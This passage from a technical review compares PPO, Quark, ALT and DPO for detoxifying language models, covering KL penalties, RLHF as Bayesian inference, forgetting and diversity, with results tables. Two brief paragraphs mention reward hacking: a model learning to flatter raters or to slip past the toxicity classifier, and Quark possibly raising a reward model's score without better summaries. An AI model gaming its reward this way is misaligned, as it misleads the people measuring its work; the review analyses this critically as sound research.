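The distributions in the third and fourth rows are equally far from the base. The penalised reward achieves a higher average reward by replacing borderline text with clean text, but it leaves about a quarter of the toxic text. Conditioning removes all the toxic text and slightly increases the borderline share. No distribution at the same distance has a higher average reward than the penalised-reward target, because it would also have a higher J, and the target already maximises J.

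Conditioning has a different advantage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that among all distributions that satisfy a yes-or-no rule every time, the base model conditioned on the rule is the closest to the base. If A is the set of permitted texts, any distribution q confined to A satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid A)\big) - \log P(A),$$

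and the first term on the right is zero only when q is the conditioned base model.

Which target is better can depend on which standard toxicity measure is used. With β = 0.2, the penalised-reward target has an expected maximum toxicity of about 0.34 and a toxicity probability of 2%. The target conditioned on a reward of at least 0.60 has a higher expected maximum toxicity, 0.40, because 25 continuations almost always include a borderline one, but its toxicity probability is zero.

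Conditioning on a "good" label can also reproduce the penalised-reward target exactly if the software assigns the label to each text at random, with probability $e^{(r-1)/\beta}$. For β = 0.2, 78% of clean texts, 14% of borderline texts and 1% of toxic texts get the label. A model that learned this labelling perfectly would, after "good", generate texts in the proportions shown in the second row of the table.

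### The cost of repeated conditioning

By the identity above, conditioning on an event A moves the model by −log P(A). This is 0.05 nats for an event with a 95% chance, 0.69 for one with an even chance and 1.61 for the best fifth of texts. Conditioning on a random label moves the model less than this. The "good" label goes to 58% of texts, and −log 0.58 is 0.55, but conditioning on it moves the model by only 0.19 nats because the label does not strictly exclude any text.

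Repeated rounds add to the distance. If a model first learns to write texts in A and then texts in a smaller set B within A, the total cost is

$$-\log P(A) - \log P(B\mid A) = -\log P(B).$$

In the idealised calculation for Quark, the best-reward token at first selects the best 1 in 5 base-model texts and, over five rounds, narrows this to the best 1 in 126, so the distance from the base model grows from 1.61 to 4.84 nats. Removing 5% of the text requires only 0.05 nats. Quark starts much further away because it selects the best fifth of texts rather than all acceptable ones.

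Ranking texts across all prompts, rather than separately for each prompt, moves the model further from its base on average. Suppose half the prompts have 35% of their continuations in the best group and the other half have 5%. The average share is still a fifth, but the distances are 1.05 and 3.00 nats, which average 2.02. Ranking separately would give a distance of 1.61 nats for every prompt.

PPO's penalty keeps the best model's distance from the base below the gain in average reward divided by β. In the example, the reward can rise by at most 0.13, so with β = 0.2 the distance stays below 0.65 nats. Quark's ranking step sets no such bound, so only its KL penalty and the number of rounds limit the distance.

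### What each KL penalty allows

PPO penalises KL(model ‖ base), and Quark penalises KL(base ‖ model). If the model never produces a small share of the text that the base model writes, PPO's KL stays small but Quark's becomes infinite. PPO's KL is larger when the model adds text that the base would almost never write. Suppose the base writes gibberish once in a billion attempts, and the model writes it 5% of the time but otherwise writes like the base. PPO's KL is then 0.84 nats and Quark's is 0.05.

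PPO's penalty is small when the model stops writing toxic text, or any other small part of the base model's output, and large when it writes text the base model would hardly ever produce. Quark's penalty helps preserve the range of the base model's text but does less to stop the model from adding strange text.

The two methods also compute their penalties differently. PPO uses the log-ratio for the token it sampled. If training has changed the probabilities of two words from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is +0.59 nine times in ten and −1.61 once in ten. The average is correct, at 0.37, but single values are noisy. Quark compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each position, so its penalty has no sampling noise for a given context.

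Lu and colleagues tested how much Quark's penalty matters.

| KL term in Quark | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.031 | 13.29 |
| Approximate, one token at a time | 0.194 | 0.038 | 13.86 |
| Exact, over the whole vocabulary | 0.194 | 0.035 | 12.72 |

The exact penalty gave the most fluent text with almost the same toxicity. With a larger β, perplexity fell further and toxicity rose slightly. Lu and colleagues suspect that noise explains the poor result of the approximate version, but the formula suggests another explanation. If the software evaluates the ratio on the tokens of the training text, the training objective for each token becomes

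$$\log p_\theta - \beta\,(\log p_0 - \log p_\theta) = (1+\beta)\log p_\theta - \beta\log p_0.$$

The last term does not depend on the model being trained. The "penalty" would then only multiply the ordinary language-modelling objective by 1.05 and would not pull the model towards the base. In PPO the same ratio does pull the model back, because it is part of the reward for text sampled from the current model. If this reading is right, the first two rows describe practically the same method, and the 0.57 difference in their perplexities is due to chance. The exact penalty's advantage over no penalty is also 0.57, so the evidence that it helps is weak.

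Even without the KL penalty, Quark shows no sign of the gibberish that Abadal Lloret and colleagues had to guard against with ALT. ALT's entropy bonus may partly explain the difference, because it favours unlikely tokens. But it can't fully explain it, because ALT kept the bonus when writing summaries and stayed fluent without a KL penalty.

### RLHF as Bayesian inference

In the formula for p*, the base model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence about which texts are acceptable. Korbak and colleagues conclude that RLHF is better described as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. PPO is used to find the model closest to p*, and filtering out unsuitable samples is another way to approximate such a distribution.

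They also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL term, not reward maximisation. Maximising reward without the KL term makes the text degenerate. Generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximising a reward, gets results comparable with KL-penalised reinforcement learning. Korbak's thesis adds that the penalised reward depends on the current model's probabilities, whereas a standard reward does not depend on the learner.

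The argument implies that training needs both a reward and a KL penalty, but not that developers must combine them through reinforcement learning. Without the reward, the target distribution is the base model's own, which is as toxic as before. The claim that reward alone ruins a model looks less general now that some GRPO projects train without a KL penalty, although clipping and short runs still limit how far those models move.

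Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing settings. They also could not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Close to the base model, the formula for p* does imply such a relation:

$$\text{gain in average reward} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. In the worked example, this predicts a gain of 0.072 for β = 0.55, and the actual gain is 0.064. For β = 0.2, it predicts 0.137 and the actual gain is 0.109, because the reward is getting close to its maximum.

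In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that real RLHF models behave like a conditioned base model. The mathematical result describes training that has fully converged with an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model, whereas developers may instead stop training once the model reaches a chosen distance. They cite experiments in which, at a given distance, an explicit penalty earned more of the measured reward than early stopping but no more of the true reward. They infer that the penalty and early stopping may differ little in practice, though they do not think the formal result covers early stopping.

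A high reward may also fit more than one condition. A model trained to produce scenes that people rate as beautiful might learn either to depict beauty or to flatter the raters. Similarly, a toxicity reward could select text by polite people or by hostile people who avoid the words Perspective flags. Hubinger and colleagues suggest deriving rewards from the logarithm of an estimated probability, so that the intended condition is at least explicit, or otherwise keeping the reward bounded.

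Their third caveat is that models trained with RLHF often lose more variety than the Bayesian account predicts. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. PPO minimises KL(model ‖ target), which stays small when the model omits part of the target. The language-modelling loss minimises KL(target ‖ model), which stays small when the model adds a little text that the target excludes. An imperfect PPO model will therefore tend to lose some harmless phrasings, while an imperfect reward-conditioned model will tend to keep some toxic ones. Hubinger and colleagues still expect fine-tuning on a model's own high-reward outputs to have essentially the same effect as a reinforcement-learning update, so they don't regard a supervised loss as safe in itself.

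Some methods based on the Bayesian view leave the model unchanged. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) sample from approximately the same p* using models available only through an interface. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, estimates each one's future reward with a small trained model, and periodically replaces poor attempts with copies of promising ones. With enough computation at generation time, it outperformed smaller open models trained with GRPO on tasks such as online shopping.

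### Loss of variety under a KL penalty

Recent papers disagree about whether a KL penalty preserves variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that p* gives some probability to every text the base model can write, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reach almost the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Both are right about the mathematics, but a text whose probability is positive but only one in a billion will almost certainly not appear in 25 samples.

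The ratio between two texts under p* is

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.2, a reward difference of 0.01 between two texts changes the ratio of their probabilities by 5%. With β = 0.001, the same difference changes the ratio by a factor of about 22,000, and the optimal model produces almost only the highest-scoring texts. If two texts have equal rewards, their ratio stays the same as in the base model for any β. A correct solution that the base model rarely produces therefore stays rare compared with a common correct one.

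Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of many does. They attribute this to the KL direction that PPO uses and recommend trying other divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the direction less important than the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards.

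The worked example supports their point. If reward maximisation uses KL(base ‖ model) as its penalty, the optimum is

$$p(y) = \frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For β = 0.2, the result is 0.891, 0.099 and 0.010. The toxic continuation keeps ten times as much probability as with PPO's penalty, so the direction matters at this strength. But as β approaches zero, the clean continuation again takes all the probability. Reversing the penalty changes how the model approaches collapse without preventing it.

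GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but rare texts until all good texts are equally probable under p*. If one of two equally good texts is 100 times as probable as the other under the base model, the rarer one needs an extra reward of β log 100, or 0.92 for β = 0.2. In their experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

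For toxicity, the base model's preferences are mostly worth keeping. A string of random letters may have an excellent toxicity score, but it should not become as common as a sentence. Conditioning on "not toxic" preserves the base ratios among all clean texts, as p* does among texts with equal rewards, so the criticism of keeping those ratios applies to both methods and matters little for toxicity. Conditioning has an advantage over a weak KL penalty because texts with the same label are treated alike, even if their scores differ. A noisy difference between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 has no effect unless the boundary between two groups falls there. Quark loses part of this advantage when it repeatedly raises the boundary of its best group.

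### Forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised training

Moving far from the base model can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO runs used only a reward for success, with no explicit KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on general knowledge, common sense, programming and other skills.

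As the models trained with GRPO improved at the new task, their older skills stayed nearly unchanged. The models given supervised training lost a substantial part of those skills, most sharply in mathematics. KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment that the researchers could run to convergence.

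That smaller experiment shows why reinforcement learning moved the model less. A network had to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training imposed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while reinforcement learning let the network keep giving the correct answers it already tended to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original probabilities and used those for supervised training, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the loss function did not cause the difference.

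In a comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions, the important difference was whether the model trained on its own current output, which protected older skills. GRPO behaved much like a method that samples answers from the current model and fine-tunes only on the correct ones. Fine-tuning on outside answers caused more forgetting, with or without incorrect answers as negative examples.

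This result counts against DAPT, which trains on outside documents, more than against reward-conditioned training. Quark and ALT use a supervised loss, but they train on text the model itself generated. They differ somewhat from the successful methods because both keep old samples in the pool and also train on poor texts under other labels. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test methods that learn from both old and new samples.

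Their best predictor of forgetting was KL(base ‖ model), the direction that Quark penalises, though the other direction was almost as good in the small experiment (93%). For toxicity, KL(base ‖ model) could overstate forgetting. In the worked example, it is infinite for the target that only drops the toxic 5%, even though removing insults need not harm a model's arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues use perplexity as a stand-in for distance from the base, but it captures only part of the KL divergence, which splits into two terms:

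$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p_0(y) \;-\; H(p).$$

The first term, like perplexity, is small when the base model gives the text a high probability. The second, the entropy H, is large when the output is varied. Suppose a model always writes the same 20-token sentence, to which the base model gives a probability of $10^{-12}$. The base model's perplexity on that sentence is only 4, which looks excellent, but the entropy is zero, so the model is 28 nats from its base.

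## Direct comparisons of toxicity, fluency and diversity

Maximising a penalised reward and conditioning on a reward can in theory lead to the same model, but neither method fully reaches its target in practice, so only experiments can show which one produces less toxic or more fluent text. Two experiments, both from papers with Ximing Lu as first author, compared PPO and Quark for reducing toxicity. Quark's text was less toxic in the first experiment, and PPO's was less toxic in the second.

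### Quark against PPO in 2022

Lu and colleagues applied both methods to GPT-2 Large, with Perspective API as the reward. They tested the models on the usual 10,000 non-toxic prompts and on WritingPrompts, a collection of short-story ideas used only for testing.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Expected maximum toxicity, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
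| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.85 | 0.572 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.80 | 0.234 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 | 0.193 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.343 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.84 | 0.261 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.442 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 | 0.544 |

PPO and Quark both reduced toxicity far more than the older methods did. Quark's expected maximum toxicity was 10% lower than PPO's on the main test and 18% lower on the story prompts. On the story prompts, its toxicity probability was 0.018, compared with 0.048 for PPO. Quark also reduced fluency less, raising perplexity by 1.16 points compared with 2.96 for PPO. Their distinct-2 scores were equal and slightly below the base model's.

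Only the first three perplexities are comparable with each other. The other four come from the 2021 calculation. GPT-2 Large scored 25.45 in that calculation, so DExperts and DAPT made the text only moderately less predictable.

Based on the toxicity probabilities, the PPO model produced at least one toxic continuation for about 440 of the 10,000 prompts, compared with 350 for Quark. This gap is too large to come from the choice of prompts alone. But Lu and colleagues trained each model once and report no error bars, so a second training run might have given a different gap.

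The Quark ablations give a rough idea of how much results can vary between runs. Quark without a KL penalty and Quark with the approximate penalty were probably the same method in practice, yet their toxicity probabilities were 0.031 and 0.038. That difference of 0.007 is nearly as large as the 0.009 between PPO and Quark. PPO and Quark also differ by 0.022 in expected maximum toxicity and 1.80 in perplexity. These gaps seem more reliable, because the two ablation runs differed by only 0.002 and 0.57. However, this is a single pair of runs, and PPO may vary more from run to run than Quark does.

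The quality of the PPO baseline is a larger uncertainty. Quark's own developers built the baseline and did not report its settings. Changing the KL penalty alone would probably not have put PPO ahead on both fluency and toxicity, because adjusting it improves one and worsens the other. Better settings for the learning rate or the value network could have improved both.

Lu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large to write more positive or more negative text, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Quark was again slightly ahead. After negative prompts, 46.6% of its continuations were positive, compared with 43.1% for PPO. When the aim was negative text, 27.5% of Quark's continuations of positive prompts were still positive, compared with 32.2% of PPO's. Quark's perplexity was lower in both directions. These results make it less likely that Quark won by chance, but they don't rule out a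 weak PPO implementation, because the same team built both PPO baselines.

### Human ratings

For the human evaluation, crowdworkers saw continuations from two models and judged which was less toxic, which was more topical and which was more fluent. Topical meant that the text was natural and relevant and followed logically from the prompt. Three people rated each comparison. The table shows how often they favoured Quark and how often they favoured PPO. They presumably saw no difference in the remaining cases.

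| Judgement | Main test: Quark | Main test: PPO | Story prompts: Quark | Story prompts: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic | 12% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| More topical | 22% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| More fluent | 28% | 18% | 32% | 20% |

In human ratings on the main test, Quark tied with both PPO and DAPT on toxicity, and with DExperts on topicality. On the story prompts, it tied with unmodified GPT-2 on topicality. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that raters found Quark's text less toxic, more topical and more fluent than that of every baseline on both sets of prompts.

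The evaluation was also small. It had 1,200 comparisons in total, which works out at 100 for each pair of models on each set of prompts. If each comparison counts as one vote, a result of 22 to 14 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time between equally good models. Pooling the two sets of prompts gives a clearer picture:

- On topicality, Quark won 54 comparisons and PPO 31, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time.
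- On fluency, the result was 60 to 38, with a probability of about 3%.
- On toxicity, it was 27 to 20, which is well within chance.

Quark's text therefore probably did read better than this PPO model's, as the perplexities suggest. The ratings do not establish a difference in toxicity.

Human raters could hardly have detected a difference in toxicity between PPO and Quark, because both models rarely write anything toxic. If toxic continuations were spread evenly over the prompts, the toxicity probabilities would correspond to one toxic continuation in about 560 for PPO and one in 700 for Quark. The true shares are somewhat higher, since toxic text clusters on certain prompts, but a sample of a few hundred continuations would still contain very few toxic ones. For example, DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's, yet raters who saw randomly chosen continuations favoured each model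 equally often. They did notice a difference between Quark and unmodified GPT-2, judging Quark less toxic 21% of the time and GPT-2 less toxic 7% of the time.

Sentiment is easier to judge in a random sample because every continuation has some. Raters found Quark's text more positive than PPO's in 16% of comparisons and less positive in 6%. When the aim was negative text, they favoured Quark's in 37% of comparisons and PPO's in 21%.

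### A second comparison, with PPO ahead

A year later, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, compared the two algorithms in a different design. They left the base model unchanged and trained a second model, the adapter, to correct it. At each step, the software multiplies the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and rescales the products:

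$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\;p_{\text{adapter}}(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the base model gives "kind" a probability of 0.6 and "rude" 0.4, while the adapter gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.54 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives the combined model's probabilities, about 0.93 and 0.07. Training changes only the adapter, but the reward is based on text from the combined model.

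The design works with any algorithm that can train the adapter to raise a reward. For toxicity, the researchers tried three such algorithms, using GPT-2 Large as both the base model and the adapter's starting point.

| Algorithm for the adapter | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 | 0.80 |
| NLPO, a variant of PPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 | 0.80 |
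| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Here PPO produced the least toxic text and Quark the most fluent. The differences are small and again reported without error bars, and perplexity rises steadily as expected maximum toxicity falls. The three results could easily lie on one trade-off curve, with the PPO run pushed slightly harder towards clean text, in which case the choice of algorithm made little difference.

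In 2022, by contrast, PPO was behind Quark on both toxicity and perplexity. PPO may have improved because the adapter design makes it more stable. The base model's probabilities remain in the product, so a token that the base model rates as very unlikely stays improbable unless the adapter raises its probability very strongly. An ordinary PPO policy has only the KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. The team may also have implemented PPO better the second time. In either case, the result weakens the argument that Quark is inherently better at reducing toxicity, but Quark had better perplexity in both experiments.

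The main results table in the 2023 paper compares the adapter's toxicity score of 0.138 with the old scores of 0.196 for Quark and 0.218 for PPO. Part of that improvement may come from newer versions of the classifier, so the comparison among the three adapters is more reliable.

### Larger models and better PPO rewards

Experiments on larger models have tested the two methods separately. Lu, Brahman and colleagues used Quark to train an adapter for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Training GPT-3 itself was impractical, so they trained a smaller model to imitate its output and used that model in its place while training the adapter. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.275 to 0.101, and perplexity rose from 10.65 to 12.68. The adapter they had trained for GPT-2 also worked on GPT-3 without further training, with a toxicity of 0.150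 and a perplexity of 10.34. They did not repeat the experiment with PPO.

*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) applied PPO, but not Quark, to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-2 Large. The method aims to improve PPO with feedback on which words are toxic. A language model acting as a critic marks the toxic passages in each continuation, and the tokens in those passages get their own rewards in addition to the usual reward at the end. For Llama 2, the same model served as writer and critic.

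| Llama 2 7B | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and one example | 0.409 | 30.9% | 0.77 |
| Instructions and three examples | 0.426 | 32.5% | 0.78 |
| PPO | 0.276 | 12.5% | 0.82 |
| PPO with critic | 0.176 | 3.7% | 0.82 |

PPO clearly beat prompting, and the critic reduced toxicity by a further 36%. To check that the critic's output mattered, Cao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with the extra rewards on randomly chosen tokens, in roughly the same proportion, and found that these rewards did not help. The critic requires more computation, but on Llama 2 the method still achieved lower toxicity than plain PPO with the same amount of computation.

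With GPT-3.5 as the critic, the same method gave GPT-2 Large an expected maximum toxicity of 0.133, a toxicity probability of 0.7% and a perplexity of 11.72. All three figures are better than Quark's from 2022, although the scores come from different years. In the setting Wu and colleagues used for their sentence-level rewards, the method reached a toxicity of 0.050, compared with their 0.081. PPO with one reward per text is therefore a fairly weak baseline for Quark. Quark also gives each whole continuation one label, and nobody in these studies tried labelling its parts separately.

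PPO's score of 0.218 comes from a single model that Lu and colleagues trained in 2022. Six of the later papers covered here reprint it, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) rescored the outputs of other methods in mid-2023 but kept the old figures for PPO and Quark, because training with an updated classifier would have produced different models. Rescoring the existing models would still have put all the figures on one scale, as the 2023 retest of Quark later did, although a full comparison would need new training.

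None of these papers trains a model larger than GPT-2 Large with both PPO and Quark, and none comes from a team that independently used both methods to reduce toxicity.

### ALT on toxicity and summaries

ALT, the version of reward-conditioned training that uses words as labels, has the lowest toxicity of the methods in the standard tables. Abadal Lloret and colleagues report an expected maximum toxicity of 0.082, a toxicity probability of 0.004 and a perplexity of 12.31. Its distinct-2 score is 0.80, the same as for PPO and Quark.

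The claim that ALT is 62% less toxic than PPO compares an ALT score from 2023 with a PPO score from 2022. If the newer classifier had lowered PPO's score by the same proportion as Quark's, PPO would have scored about 0.165, and ALT would be roughly 50% less toxic.

The story prompts have a similar problem. ALT scored 0.113 on them, and the paper attributes the drop from Quark's 0.193 to using words. Lu and colleagues had published the same 0.193 in 2022, so the researchers seem to have retested Quark only on the main prompts.

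The researchers' experiment with summaries of Reddit posts is less favourable to Quark. For PPO, they used a model published by the company CarperAI instead of training their own.

| Method | Average reward | Perplexity | Average length | Training prompts | Preferred to PPO by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 67.5 | 116,000 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49.4 | 19,000 | 36% |
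| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46.1 | 19,000 | 50% |

Quark earned a higher reward than PPO and produced more predictable text, but GPT-4 chose its summaries over PPO's only 36% of the time. On 100 news articles, a kind of text not in the training data, GPT-4 chose Quark's summaries 40% of the time and ALT's 48%. Length may explain part of Quark's poor result, because GPT-4 tends to prefer longer summaries and PPO's were over a third longer than Quark's. But ALT's summaries were even shorter than Quark's, and GPT-4 chose them about as often as PPO's.

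A higher reward and a lower perplexity together did not guarantee better summaries, possibly because Quark learned to raise the reward model's score in ways that did not improve the text. This matters for toxicity too, because the claim that Quark beats PPO there relies mainly on the score that both methods were trained to improve. However, a toxicity classifier is a simpler reward than a model of people's preferences between summaries, and Quark had no comparable failure in the human ratings of its toxicity experiment.

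ALT matched PPO with about a sixth of the training prompts ("around 20%" in the paper's wording), but it still needed a lot of generated text. In each of ten rounds, it generated 96 summaries for each of 2,048 posts, almost two million summaries in all, and then trained on ten per post. This approach is useful when prompts are scarce and a reward model can score text with little compute, but it would be impractical if people had to judge every summary.

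### DPO in the later tables

Recent tables often include DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts, with an expected maximum toxicity of 0.180. The figure comes from *TRACE Back from the Future*, which adapted the code from an earlier study of DPO and toxicity and ran it on two models.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
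| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large with DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 0.23 | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B with DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 14.39 | 0.74 |

DPO is probably somewhat worse than Quark at reducing toxicity, and its rank relative to PPO is unclear. DPO's toxicity score of 0.180 is lower than Quark's 0.196 and PPO's 0.218, but its base model also scored much lower, at 0.385 compared with the older base figure of 0.527. DPO's score is 53% below that of its base model, while PPO's is 59% below the older figure and Quark's is 63% below it. The retested Quark model also scored lower than DPO, at 0.148, although the two scores may still come from different versions of the classifier.

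Yidou-Weng and colleagues reprint the DPO result for GPT-2, a toxicity probability of 0.026. This is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among 25, as the fuller table in their appendix shows. Their main table labels it average toxicity, so a reader could mistake it for DPO's mean toxicity score.

*TRACE Back from the Future* crosses out the perplexities of PPO, Quark and DPO because they are lower than the base model's 25.57, which it takes as a sign of unnatural, repetitive text. This is a mistake for PPO and Quark, whose perplexities of 14.27 and 12.47 come from the 2022 calculation. The base model scored 11.31 in that calculation, so both methods made the text less predictable. The suspicion is better founded for DPO, because the same team measured it and the base model together.

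Abadal Lloret and colleagues compared reward-conditioned training with DPO in dialogue, testing their dialogue version of ALT against a publicly available DPO model of the same size. ALT gave fewer harmful answers and was nearly as helpful as the DPO model. GPT-3.5 judged the answers and had also supplied the labels for ALT's training, which may have favoured ALT.

### Diversity for a single prompt

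In 2022, PPO and Quark both reduced variety slightly, lowering distinct-2 from 0.85 to 0.80 and distinct-3 from 0.85 to 0.84. DPO lowered distinct-2 by more than twice as much, from 0.87 to 0.76 on GPT-2 Large.

*TRACE Back from the Future* also reports entropy, which measures variety from the model's probabilities rather than from repeated phrases. The entropy of continuations of a given prompt fell from 52.06 for GPT-2 Large to 39.52 for the DPO model. If entropy is measured in nats and the continuations are 20 tokens long, the average uncertainty per token was equivalent to a choice among about 13 equally likely options for the base model and about 7 for the DPO model. Comparable figures for PPO and Quark would be useful, because two models with the same distinct-2 can differ greatly in entropy.

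The loss of diversity was less apparent when a language model judged the text. GPT-4o-mini rated all 25 continuations of each prompt together on a scale from 1 to 5. For Gemma-2B, DPO lowered the diversity rating only from 2.93 to 2.86, although distinct-2 had fallen from 0.86 to 0.74. The fluency rating rose from 3.76 to 3.94, so DPO's low perplexity may partly reflect better sentences and not only repetition.

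### Diversity across prompts

Distinct-n compares only continuations of the same prompt, so it doesn't detect repetition across prompts. Suppose one model produces the same four continuations for a prompt about football and a prompt about cooking, while another produces four for the football prompt and a different four for the cooking prompt. Both models can have the same distinct-n, although the first produces only four different continuations in total and the second produces eight.

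The entropy of a model's whole output, H(Y), separates the two kinds of variety:

$$H(Y) = H(Y\mid X) + I(X;Y).$$

Here H(Y | X) is the average variety for a single prompt, which distinct-n roughly tracks. The mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much a continuation reveals about its prompt. In the example, with two equally likely prompts, H(Y | X) is 2 bits for both models, and I(X; Y) is 0 for the first model and 1 bit for the second.

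Training against a reward could reduce I(X; Y) if the model finds a topic or tone that scores well after any prompt. The sentiment experiment offers slight evidence of this. Lu and colleagues print three continuations from the PPO model trained to write positive text, and two of them turn into film criticism. One follows a prompt comparing Americans with Western Europeans and ends with "My first gripe with this film". The sentiment classifier was trained on sentences from film reviews, which may be why the model produced such text. The three Quark samples stay closer to their prompts. Three samples prove little, but a model that often drifted into film criticism could easily have a high distinct-n, because film reviews differ in their wording.

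Researchers have found this kind of sameness in larger tests of RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, using two tasks: summarising text and following instructions. Models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs for any one input were much less varied. By some measures, their outputs for different inputs were also more alike.

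That study does not show that Quark preserves more variety than PPO. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning imitates a fixed set of human-written answers, whereas Quark repeatedly trains on its own output and generates text like the best-scoring part of it. When Quark trained only on its best-scoring outputs, its text became far more repetitive than the PPO model's, even though the loss was supervised.

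GX-Chen and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2026) later studied the loss of diversity under a KL penalty, but they did not compare PPO with Quark either.

For toxicity, the missing measurement of diversity across prompts would be easy to make, because the standard test already generates all the text it requires. Researchers could pool one continuation for each of the 10,000 test prompts and compute distinct-n or the similarity in meaning between random pairs. Doing the same for the base model would show how much of the sameness came from training.

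## Choosing the level of toxicity at generation time

The comparisons with PPO use only Quark's best reward token. The other four tokens are still in the vocabulary, so after training, a user can change how toxic the text is by choosing a different one, whereas a PPO model has no such tokens.

Users may want more than one toxicity setting, partly because people disagree about which language is offensive. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also notes that toxic text can help train a better toxicity classifier.

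### Reward tokens as a dial

Lu and colleagues tracked the probability of toxicity under all five tokens during training. At every stage, the probability fell steadily from the worst token to the best, so choosing a token means choosing one of five ordered levels of toxicity.

The dial has no fixed scale, however. A token marks a text's rank in the pool, and the pool gets cleaner as training goes on. Suppose 4% of the base model's texts are toxic, all of them land in the worst fifth, and the best token never produces a toxic text. After k rounds of new samples, each as large as the original pool, the toxic share of the texts labelled r₁ is

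$$\frac{0.04}{0.2\,(k+1)} = \frac{0.2}{k+1}.$$

The share of toxic text under the worst token starts at 20% and falls to 10% after one round. After four rounds it is 4%, the same as for the base model, and after 16 it is about 1%. A finished Quark model could therefore be less toxic at its worst setting than the base model. In practice the share falls more slowly, because the model sometimes produces an insult even when given the best token, and Quark adds that insult to the pool. A developer who wants a wide range of settings might do better with a copy of the model from early in training.

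ALT's verbal labels are also relative to the pool. ALT labels the worst fifth "very toxic" even when most of that fifth is harmless. In their toxicity experiments, Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested only the "nontoxic" label, and they leave the use of several labels for users with different preferences to future work.

The toxicity of Quark's output also depends on having the right reward token before the prompt. Quark always trains with one, so a prompt without it is unlike anything in its training. The model might then write like the base model or like an average of the five groups, and the published tables don't show which. A service that uses Quark has to add the highest-reward token to every prompt, whereas a PPO model needs no token.

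### Changing the trade-off in a PPO model

In a PPO model, the reward and β fix the balance between low toxicity and closeness to the base model, so changing that balance normally requires another training run. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objects that RLHF tends to align a model with implicit values that users cannot control at run-time.

A developer who has kept the base model can get intermediate settings by mixing the two models. If p* is the ideal result of PPO training and w is a number chosen at generation time, then

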